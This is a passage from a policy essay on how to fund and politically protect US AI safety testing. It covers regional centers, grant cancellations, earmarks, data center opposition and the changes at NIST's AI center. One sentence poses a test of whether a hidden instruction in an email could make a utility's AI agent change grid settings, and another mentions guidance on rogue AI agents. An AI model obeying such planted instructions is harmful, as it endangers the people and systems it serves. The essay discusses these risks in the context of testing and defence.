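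States have had more success. In March 2025, Trump ordered the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a small agency that sends library grants to every state, to shrink to the minimum the law requires. GAO concluded in *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) that the agency had broken the impoundment law by withholding grants. Twenty-one states sued under other laws and the Constitution. They won a temporary order in May and a final ruling in November, and the agency restored its canceled grants in December.

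The library case gives supporters of spreading the money an argument that doesn't depend on Congress. When a program works through state governments, each state loses money if the president cuts it, and each has its own lawyers and can join other states in a suit. Fewer plaintiffs could sue over cuts to a federal laboratory in one city. But the argument only applies to states whose leaders are willing to sue a president. Nearly all of the 21 states that sued had Democratic attorneys general, and many Republican states didn't join even though their own libraries had lost grants.

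### Cancellations in states that voted Democratic

Spreading money also lets a president cut it only in places run by the other party. On October 1, 2025, the first day of the shutdown, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced the cancellation of nearly $8 billion in climate-related projects and named 16 states, all of which had voted for Harris. The next day, the Energy Department said it was ending 321 awards for 223 projects, worth about $7.6 billion, because they didn't meet the country's energy needs or make economic sense.

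The cuts included two of seven regional hydrogen hubs, one in California and one in the Pacific Northwest. The hubs are groups of companies and public bodies that were to produce and use hydrogen fuel. Those centered on the Gulf Coast and Appalachia kept their money at the time. If the department had simply decided that hydrogen was a bad investment, it would probably have cut hubs in both sets of states.

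Grant recipients led by the city of Saint Paul, Minnesota, sued. The government's lawyers conceded that a project's location in a Democratic-leaning state had been a primary reason for cutting its grant. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that selecting grants this way violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. But the ruling covered only seven grants, worth about $28 million, less than half a percent of the total cut.

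This selective method weakens the mutual protection among lawmakers that Weingast described. Republicans from states that kept their grants had no local loss to complain about, and Democrats from the 16 states controlled neither chamber. In April 2025, by contrast, the MEP cutoff hit Iowa, Kansas and Mississippi along with Delaware and Hawaii, and the administration reversed it in two weeks. The size and purpose of the spending may also explain the different outcomes. The ten MEP centers cost a few million dollars in total, whereas the energy grants cost billions and paid for climate policies that Trump had campaigned against.

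A president who disliked AI safety testing could use the same method on thirty regional centers, closing fifteen and keeping the rest open as a reward. A single national center would be harder to target this way, because closing it would hurt every state that relied on its tests.

### How quickly local support works

Repealing the IRA's tax credits took an act of Congress, but a president can slow payments to a regional center without one. Local supporters can then complain, ask Congress for stricter instructions or go to court. Complaints from MEP's supporters got results within about two weeks. Stricter instructions from Congress took more than nine months and didn't stop the delays. The states that sued over library grants waited about two months for a temporary order and nearly nine months for their money.

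The quickest victory came when the threat was easiest to see. Ten centers lost their funding on the same day, which was news that every client could understand. It is much harder to rally people around a contract that arrives six weeks late, even if the delay has forced the center to lay off two advisers. NIST also never had to confront the whole network at once, because the agreements expire in groups. If thirty AI centers' agreements expired on the same day, sixty senators would have a reason to object together, but a single missed deadline could leave all thirty centers without money.

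Support from powerful members of Congress doesn't solve the problem either. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee that writes NIST's budget. He is about as well placed as any senator could be to protect a NIST center in Kansas, but the state's MEP center was still waiting for its contract a week after the April 2026 deadline.

Republicans eventually joined the fight in public. Ohio's two Republican senators, Jon Husted and Bernie Moreno, led the Defend American Manufacturing Act with Schiff and another Democrat. Putre (2026), in *Bipartisan 'Defend American Manufacturing Act' Aims to Protect Manufacturing Extension Partnerships*, described the bill in July as a response to the administration's attempts to end MEP. Ohio's center was suspended at the time, so the state's senators had an unusually concrete reason to act.

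The Senate bill would bar the Commerce Department from suspending, canceling or refusing to renew a center's funding unless the center got a bad evaluation. A center on probation would keep its money while it fixed its problems, and the department would have to decide its future within 180 days. If the department canceled an agreement, it would have 30 days to open a competition for a new operator. Applicants would have at most 90 days to apply, and the department would have another 30 to choose. A state could still be without an operator for five months. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

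A factory adviser in Wichita may be willing to wait out a two-month gap in federal funding, especially if state money and client fees cover part of the payroll, but a specialist in testing AI models has much better offers elsewhere. The Kansas testing center could lose half of its forty people before a court issues its first order, and the government would struggle to rehire them whether it won or lost the case. Paying for several years of work when the agreement begins would reduce that risk, because the center wouldn't need the administration's signature every spring. A state or university could also agree in advance to cover a few months of salaries. Either measure would protect the center from a slow payment better than a letter from the state's congressional delegation would.

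## How much AI safety spending a district would need

A state could fund the Kansas center's forty jobs through a three-month gap in federal money for about $2.5 million. That assumes each job costs $250,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office space, equipment and management. The same assumption gives a rough cost for a whole network of centers.

### What different budgets would buy

The federal AI center gets about $10 million a year, and the largest amount in the current proposals is $100 million. Twenty centers with 50 staff each would cost $250 million. The table divides each budget equally among different numbers of places.

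| Places sharing the money | $10 million | $100 million | $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 435 House districts | $23,000 (0.1 jobs) | $230,000 (0.9 jobs) | $575,000 (2.3 jobs) |
| 50 states | $200,000 (0.8 jobs) | $2 million (8 jobs) | $5 million (20 jobs) |
| 20 sites | $500,000 (2 jobs) | $5 million (20 jobs) | $12.5 million (50 jobs) |
| 5 sites | $2 million (8 jobs) | $20 million (80 jobs) | $50 million (200 jobs) |

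The current budget would pay one person in each House district for about five weeks. Even $100 million would fund slightly less than one job per district.

The cost could be higher. According to Gates and Szakal, the White House wants to add $17 million to the center's budget. If that money is for the 34 new AI positions at NIST, each position would cost $500,000, presumably because some of the money would pay for computing and outside experts. At that rate, twenty centers would cost $500 million a year, more than half of what NIST now gets for its laboratories.

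MEP supports a much wider network on $175 million, about $3.4 million for each of its 51 centers. The explanatory statement for Congress' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* requires at least 85 percent of the money to go directly to the centers, which leaves about $2.9 million each. That is only about $106,000 in federal money for each of the nearly 1,400 advisers, because states and clients pay much of the cost. An AI network that split its costs evenly in this way could run twenty centers on $125 million of federal money, but it would need another $125 million from other funders.

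A center with fifty jobs would also be easy to overlook, because it would employ about one in every 15,000 residents of an average House district, which has about 760,000 people. Riley County, Kansas, the home of Kansas State University, has about 72,000 people. A testing center there would need around 920 employees and $230 million a year to match the Ford battery plant in Michigan, which has one job for every 78 people. The government would have to pay this every year, while a battery factory is supposed to pay its workers from battery sales.

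Twenty centers in twenty states would give forty senators a local reason to defend the program. It takes 41 to block most bills, so one more state would be enough if every senator put the local center first. But if senators defended local jobs only as often as in the F-22 vote (at most 40 out of 88), supporters would need centers in 46 states to get 41 votes, which would cost $575 million a year. This estimate is rough because it relies on one vote. Blocking a spending bill would also hold up money for every other agency the bill funds.

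### Clients and universities

The number of clients may matter more than the number of jobs, though. A small center that helped local organizations test the AI systems they buy could have many more clients than employees, as MEP's centers do.

A hospital in Wichita might want to know whether a program that reads chest scans works as well on scans from its older machines as it did in the company's trials. The center could run the program on past scans with known diagnoses and report where it fails. A rural electric cooperative might ask whether a hidden instruction in an email could make its AI agent change grid settings. A small bank might want to check that its chatbot doesn't reveal one customer's account information to another.

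For years, some of these organizations have been under pressure to do such checks. In 2011, federal regulators told banks to validate the models they rely on, including those they buy from other companies. Operators of the main power grid need plans for managing cybersecurity risks from their suppliers. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals to look for discrimination in software used in decisions about patients. Large banks employ their own testers, but most small hospitals and cooperatives couldn't afford one.

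The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, 4,000 banks and 3,000 electric utilities, or about 30 potential clients per congressional district. If half of the Kansas center's forty people tested systems for such clients, and each could test ten a year, they would serve 200 clients a year at a cost of $25,000 per client. Those clients would be scattered across the state, and most would already belong to trade associations with lobbyists in Washington.

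Clients also wouldn't need a center nearby, because much of this testing can happen remotely. One national center could have clients in every district without splitting up the team that tests for dangerous abilities. This is probably a better way for a small program to reach many districts than giving each one a single job.

However, nobody knows how many clients would want the service. Consulting firms might complain about a subsidized competitor, and a hospital that got one free test might not lobby very hard for another. The work would also take staff away from the center's original purpose. If half of them tested hospital and bank software, only twenty would be left to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

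A safety center at a university could win more political support than its payroll alone would, because the university can also use it to recruit faculty and compete for other grants. Universities already ask their lawmakers for AI money. The 2026 earmarks include a center for "trustworthy" AI at Old Dominion University in Virginia and a similar project at Grand Valley State University in Michigan. Citizens Against Government Waste's *The University of Alabama in Huntsville* lists $4.2 million for a facility that will study AI for space and defense. These projects may not involve testing AI for dangerous abilities, but they show that a university doesn't need the prospect of hundreds of new jobs to ask for federal help.

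### Computing brings few jobs and many objections

In 2024, Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Louisiana with about 500 permanent jobs, one for every $20 million. Microsoft promised about 800 jobs for more than $7 billion of data centers in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, or one for roughly every $9 million.

At those rates, a $250 million computing cluster for safety research would have 12 to 28 permanent employees. If the chips lasted five years, the cluster would cost $50 million a year before electricity, and the same money could employ 200 testers. A small cluster might need somewhat more staff for its size, and construction would briefly employ more people.

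Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) describes a series of Heatmap Pro polls that asked registered voters the same question each time. In August 2025, 42 percent said they would oppose a new data center near their home and 43 percent said they would support one. Opposition rose to 51 percent by February 2026 and about 75 percent by August.

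Other polls put opposition lower but still find a majority. Rasmussen Reports found 57 percent opposed to local construction in November 2026 (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*). The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 66 percent opposed, with majorities in both parties. The differences may come from how the pollsters worded the question and whom they asked, so the change in Heatmap's results is more informative than any single percentage. In Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters, more than three-quarters of residents oppose new data centers (Wood, 2026, *Most Maryland residents don't want new data centers, UMBC poll finds*).

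Opponents have also stopped or slowed many projects:

- In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* gives $156 billion for the whole of 2025.
- The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March, Fortune (2026) reported.
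- New York adopted a statewide moratorium in July, according to Otchere (2026), in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*.
- By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*.

The dollar totals call for some caution because they include delayed projects, which may still go ahead, as well as canceled ones. But they leave little doubt that a new data center is now a political risk for a local official.

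A safety cluster might still face local opposition despite its purpose. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the summer of 2026, 61 percent of adults opposed a local data center, up 12 points in four months. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. With majorities that large, many people must hold both views. They might support AI safety in general and still oppose the cluster at a local meeting.

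A safety cluster's small size would help limit local opposition. Assuming that a data center costs about $50 million per megawatt of power, including chips, a $250 million cluster would use about 5 megawatts, roughly as much as 4,000 homes. Meta planned its Louisiana site for more than 2,000 megawatts. A 5-megawatt cluster could go in an existing computing building at a university or national laboratory, where few neighbors would notice it. Its operator could also pay for its electricity. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softens when companies promise to cover power costs and reduce local environmental damage.

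A large new building for safety computing would probably create more opponents than supporters nearby, while a small one on an existing campus might create neither. Its supporters would mostly be the researchers who use it, wherever they live. Opposition also extends beyond the neighbors. A separate Fortune article (2026) reported that only 8 percent of people who oppose data centers live near one, so keeping the chips away from houses wouldn't satisfy everyone.

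### Ways to place the money

Supporters would also need a way to choose the sites. One option is a competition in which an agency picks the strongest applications, as the Commerce Department does with its Tech Hubs program, which received $41 million for fiscal 2026. A competition gives AI testing the best chance of going to people who can do it, but an unfriendly administration could write the criteria or delay the awards.

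A formula divides money by a fixed rule, such as population or an equal amount per state. This makes it harder for a president to favor allies, but every state gets money, even if it has no one to do the work.

The government could also keep its main center in one place and sign contracts for specialized help. For example, NIST might pay a few pathogen experts at Kansas State to design test questions. Contracts can be small and go to whoever has the skills a test requires. But they create weaker local ties than a center would, because the government can usually cancel them at its convenience and another state's university may win the next one.

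Earmarks let members of Congress choose which projects to fund. NIST's research earmarks grew from 20 projects worth $37.6 million in fiscal 2022 to 239 projects worth $405.3 million in fiscal 2026, according to Kimball and Teske's *Welcome to NIST*. In its 2026 budget submission, NIST (2025) proposed eliminating the $222.8 million it had last received for them, but Congress raised the amount by more than 80 percent.

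Research earmarks can pay for equipment and staff but not for a new building. NIST pays for buildings from a separate construction account, where earmarks fell from $80.2 million in 2024 to zero in 2025, then rose to $257.9 million in 2026. In principle, a senator could use an earmark in this account to build secured testing rooms at a university.

The process is simple for a university whose senator will ask the Appropriations Committee to fund a named project. The committee lists the project and an amount in the statement that accompanies the spending act. NIST's *2026 Congressionally Identified Construction Grant Program* (2026) then limits applications to the listed recipients. NIST reviews the technical plans, keeps 1 percent for its own costs and awards the rest. The university doesn't have to contribute any money, and construction normally has to finish within three years. NIST also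 asks that signs at the site acknowledge it, so local people have at least one way to learn who helped pay for the project.

Ten projects received this money in 2026. Nine were at colleges and universities, and one was at a nature reserve in New Hampshire. Several were for medical research, and none was for testing AI. Together, they received slightly more than it would cost to run twenty AI testing centers for a year. Over several years, the centers would cost more than the projects, because a university pays for construction once while testers need salaries every year.

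### Every district or the right ones

NIST's two kinds of earmarks show what happens when lawmakers spread money widely and when they concentrate it.

| 2026 earmarks | Research account | Construction account |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 239 | 10 |
| Total | $405.3 million | $257.9 million |
| Average project | $1.7 million | $25.8 million |
| Places | 44 states and Washington, D.C. | 6 states |
| Sponsors | Members of both chambers | Senators only |

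The research account comes close to the arrangement Weingast described, in which nearly everyone gets something. Many House Democrats, though in the minority, each got exactly $1,031,000 for a project. That would pay about four AI testers for a year, too few to run a serious testing program.

The construction money mostly went to states with powerful senators. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, the former Republican leader, sponsored $105 million of it for two universities. Patty Murray of Washington sponsored $50 million, Susan Collins of Maine $45 million and Jerry Moran of Kansas $44 million. Together, the four sponsored about 95 percent of the total. Collins chairs the Appropriations Committee, Murray is its senior Democrat and Moran chairs the subcommittee that funds NIST. All ten projects had at least one sponsor on the committee.

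This is stronger evidence of committee influence than most studies of military contracts have found, probably because the senators chose these projects themselves, whereas defense officials have to justify a contract on other grounds. But it covers only one year and ten projects, and it doesn't show that the money made anyone more loyal to NIST. Once a university has its building, the senator who sponsored it has little reason to fight for the agency's budget the following year, while a center with salaries to pay would need its senator's help every year.

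Placing AI safety spending in the districts of the right appropriations committee members would cost much less than placing it in every district. With $100 million, ten sites could each have forty employees. Ten sites aren't enough to win a House floor vote, but a small program rarely needs one of its own because its budget is usually a line or two in a much larger agreement. A few appropriators can keep those lines in, though they would be much less help if a president of their own party opposed the funding.

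Committee members also lose their positions, so a network designed around the chairmen of 2026 would already need new patrons. Collins and Moran will lose their chairmanships when Democrats take over the Senate in January. McConnell and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, who sponsored the nature reserve project, didn't run for reelection.

Choosing senior members from both parties would reduce this risk. Democrats were in the minority when Congress passed the 2026 act, but Democratic senators still sponsored about a quarter of the construction money. The House Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2027 bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), includes $274.6 million in research earmarks but no construction earmarks. All ten of the 2026 construction projects came from the Senate, so senators may add some before the two chambers agree.

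Kansas State would be a reasonable choice whichever party controlled the Senate. It has a federal animal disease laboratory next door, one of the ten construction earmarks, and a senator who will probably remain influential on the subcommittee after losing the chairmanship. Few places have both suitable scientists and an influential senator. If supporters can't find both in one place, they should put the dangerous-capability tests where the scientists are and offer the senator's state work that is easier to relocate, such as training or help for local hospitals that want to test their software.

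## Whether local beneficiaries defend the purpose or only the money

A Kansas senator could save forty jobs at Kansas State without caring what work they involve. If an administration told the staff to stop testing models for biological risks and start helping companies write voluntary standards, the payroll would stay the same and the program would continue, but without the tests that justified it.

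The federal AI center has no local constituency, and its budget held steady while the administration changed its mission, its leaders and what it could publish. The center also gained a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund.

### What changed at the federal AI center

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the name of NIST's AI center in June 2025. Its current mission statement, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, but also testing models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Brad Carson, the president of Americans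 for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as a continuation of the "core mission". Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name that year and went on testing models, so a new name is weak evidence that the work will stop.

The trouble over leadership began in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the center. He lost the job after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened, partly out of hostility toward Anthropic, but a department official thanked Burns and said it had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*).

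In June, the administration told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on AI security. According to a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), under the order the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency would develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

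One reasonable argument for secrecy is that a public report on which model is best at breaking into computers helps criminals choose one. But the report also helps hospitals and banks judge the danger, and the model's developer usually knows the answer already.

The center still publishes some research, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped. NIST lists several items since June, including assessments of three Chinese models. The order seems to have mainly affected findings about American models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The assessment doesn't name the American models, although the center's 2025 report on the Chinese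 company DeepSeek named the ones used for comparison.

Some findings about Chinese models also disappeared. In August, Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained to Lutnick that the center no longer published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

The last change concerned who supervises the staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press described the arrangement as informal. ABC News reported that some critics feared the White House would soften findings to please the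 technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center prominence and money.

The center's technical work has held up better than its independence. In October, the center joined the NSA and others in issuing guidance on incidents involving advanced AI (NSA, 2026). The guidance lists ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that go out of control, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026). With NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the center asked for comments on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. The Kansas center would do that kind of work.

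But good tests are of limited use if nobody acts on them. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it still tests the most advanced models. It seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted access to that model, but the test seems to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models, and list none found by the American center.

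### What Kansas would have had reason to resist

Suppose the Kansas center had been part of the federal AI center throughout these changes.

| Change | Reason given or reported | Likely effect on the forty jobs |
|---|---|---|
| New name and mission, June 2025 | Helping American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure | None |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | The department preferred someone else | None |
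| Halt to reports on leading models, June 2026 | National security | None, or a gain if classified work expanded |
| Missing findings on Chinese propaganda, by August 2026 | Khanna asked for a reason | None, if the staff moved to other tests |
| Closer White House supervision, October and November 2026 | Poor coordination with the Commerce Department | A few jobs lost, if the officials worked in Kansas |

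Only the last change might have cost Kansas any jobs. The halt to publication could even have helped, if it brought the university a contract for classified testing. The university's president would then have been unlikely to complain that the results were secret.

The lawmakers who did complain had other motives. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued that public research helps American companies compete and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, worried about propaganda and hacking. Neither mentioned local jobs. Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York also asked the White House to explain how it assesses models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

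Budd wrote on June 26, and the Associated Press was still reporting on the halt in November. In 2025, by contrast, the administration restored funding to ten MEP centers, which advise machine shops, about two weeks after cutting it off. Local interests defending money seem to get faster results than lawmakers defending a purpose. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since no one had a national security reason to withhold the MEP funding.

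### How organizations keep going while their goals change

In 1911, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that Europe's socialist parties had become more interested in preserving themselves than in bringing about socialism. Their officials depended on party salaries, and a risky campaign could destroy the party that paid them. Sociologists later used the term goal displacement for this pattern, in which keeping an organization alive replaces the goal it was set up to achieve.

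Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, in 1933 to control floods, produce electricity and develop a poor region. To win over the many local interests that distrusted it, TVA let the valley's agricultural colleges run most of its farm program. The colleges worked closely with the Farm Bureau, which mainly represented better-off farmers.

Philip Selznick studied the results in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The colleges and the Farm Bureau became valuable political allies, but they changed what TVA did. Its farm program paid little attention to tenant farmers and largely left out Black agricultural colleges. TVA also gave up a plan, opposed by local farm interests, to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organization brings outside groups into its decisions to reduce the threat they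 pose.

TVA may have been less reluctant than this suggests. Harcourt Morgan, the director in charge of the farm program, had been president of the University of Tennessee and shared many of the colleges' views. TVA also kept control of its dams and power lines, which mattered more to its leaders than the reservoir land did. On a generous reading, TVA gave up some secondary goals to protect its main one.

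A regional AI program could make a similar bargain. Kansas State might want the testing center to spend more time on livestock diseases. Some of that work would help with biological risks, and some would just be good agricultural research. After ten years of small adjustments, the center might have excellent relations with Kansas ranchers but few staff who could test a new AI model. The university would then have changed the center's purpose, even if no president had been hostile to it.

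### Waiting for a friendlier government

Supporters of spreading the money can reply that an office with the wrong instructions is better than no office. A later government can change the instructions in a day, but recruiting specialists, signing agreements with AI companies and building secured rooms takes much longer. Transformer names Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, among the people still at the center.

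The Environmental Protection Agency gives this reply some support. Under Anne Gorsuch, whom Ronald Reagan put in charge in 1981, the agency lost a large share of its budget and sent far fewer pollution cases to the Justice Department. She resigned in March 1983 during a fight with Congress over documents. Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first administrator, and enforcement picked up again. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, lost all its staff and never reopened.

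However, the EPA still had thousands of employees and laws that required it to regulate. The federal AI center has a small staff, some of whom have already left. A friendlier president would take office in January 2029 at the earliest, about two and a half years after the June order. By then, any reports the center had held back would describe models that few people still used.

The original AI Safety Institute gives a rough idea of how much time a surviving office would save. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, and the institute published its first joint test with Britain a year later. If restarting from nothing would again take about a year, keeping twenty regional centers open through a hostile four-year term would save that year at a cost of $1 billion, assuming they cost $250 million a year in total. That is a poor bargain if the centers do no useful safety work in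 the meantime. It is much better if they keep doing even half of their proper work, or if the government instead keeps one team of forty for $40 million over the same four years.

### The AI industry's money and the safety groups' money

Local beneficiaries would also have to compete with the AI industry for lawmakers' attention. Forty testers can't bring a county as much tax revenue as large data centers do. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, they provide more than a third of the revenue in the county's main budget. Few districts get anything close to that share, and many communities don't want data centers, but where they exist, local officials have a strong reason to keep the owners happy.

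The AI industry can spend campaign money in districts where it has built nothing. Leading the Future, which supports light, nationwide rules for AI, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In early 2026, Meta was also preparing to spend about $65 million on state elections.

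In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Carson helped found it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and they hoped to raise about $50 million for their political work. The two industry efforts started the election year with nearly four times as much money as Public First hoped to raise, though the balance may have changed by November.

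Safety groups are the only constituency that directly wants the tests to be good, but Anthropic's support for them could hurt as well as help. The center is supposed to test Anthropic's models, and Burns apparently lost the job partly because he had worked at Anthropic. If the White House sees safety testing as Anthropic's cause, the company's donations could make the center's work harder to defend.

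The industry may not want to close the center either. OpenAI has asked for more funding for it, and companies benefit from a government office that understands their models and can warn them privately about vulnerabilities. They have less reason to want public reports that embarrass them or delay a product. A senator who receives money from AI companies and has a testing site in their state could therefore please both donors and constituents by supporting a center that stays open but publishes little. This seems a greater danger to the safety work than closure, because neither group would have a reason to protest.

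### Conditions that tie the money to the work

The most obvious remedy is to require publication, which the House Science Committee's bill leaves optional. Congress could require a summary within 90 days of each test unless a named official signed a written reason for withholding it. The center would also have to tell Congress how many summaries it had withheld.

The administration would still decide what counted as a secret. It finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.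 A publication rule would therefore work better against neglect than against an administration determined to keep its results secret.

Outside reviewers could check the tests behind results that really are too dangerous to publish. The National Academies has organized expert reviews of NIST's laboratories for decades, and it could choose people with security clearances to examine the AI tests. They could tell Congress whether the center's tests were rigorous without revealing the results. But their advice wouldn't bind anyone, and the administration could delay their clearances.

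Congress could also require a minimum number of tests a year. Compliance would be easy to check, but a center could meet the requirement with bad work. If it had to complete twenty tests, it could choose small, harmless models and finish within a few months.

It might work better to give the host university its own interest in publishing. Professors need papers to win promotions and grants, and many universities refuse research contracts that let a sponsor block publication. The agreement with Kansas State could let its researchers publish after a security review of no more than 60 days. If the White House then ordered them to stop, the university would have a reason besides payroll to call its senators. This would protect research on testing methods much better than it would protect the most dangerous biological results, which would probably fail the review.

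Penalties are harder to design. If Congress cut off a Kansas center that had stopped doing safety work, the state would lose forty jobs, and its senators would fight the penalty. The more local support a program builds, the less believable the threat to cut its funding becomes.

Congress can avoid this by penalizing the officials responsible. In December 2025, it withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave lawmakers unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. It could do the same to the commerce secretary until the center's overdue reports arrived, while the testers in Kansas kept their salaries. The penalty would be small, and Congress would have to put it in a bill that the president was willing to sign.
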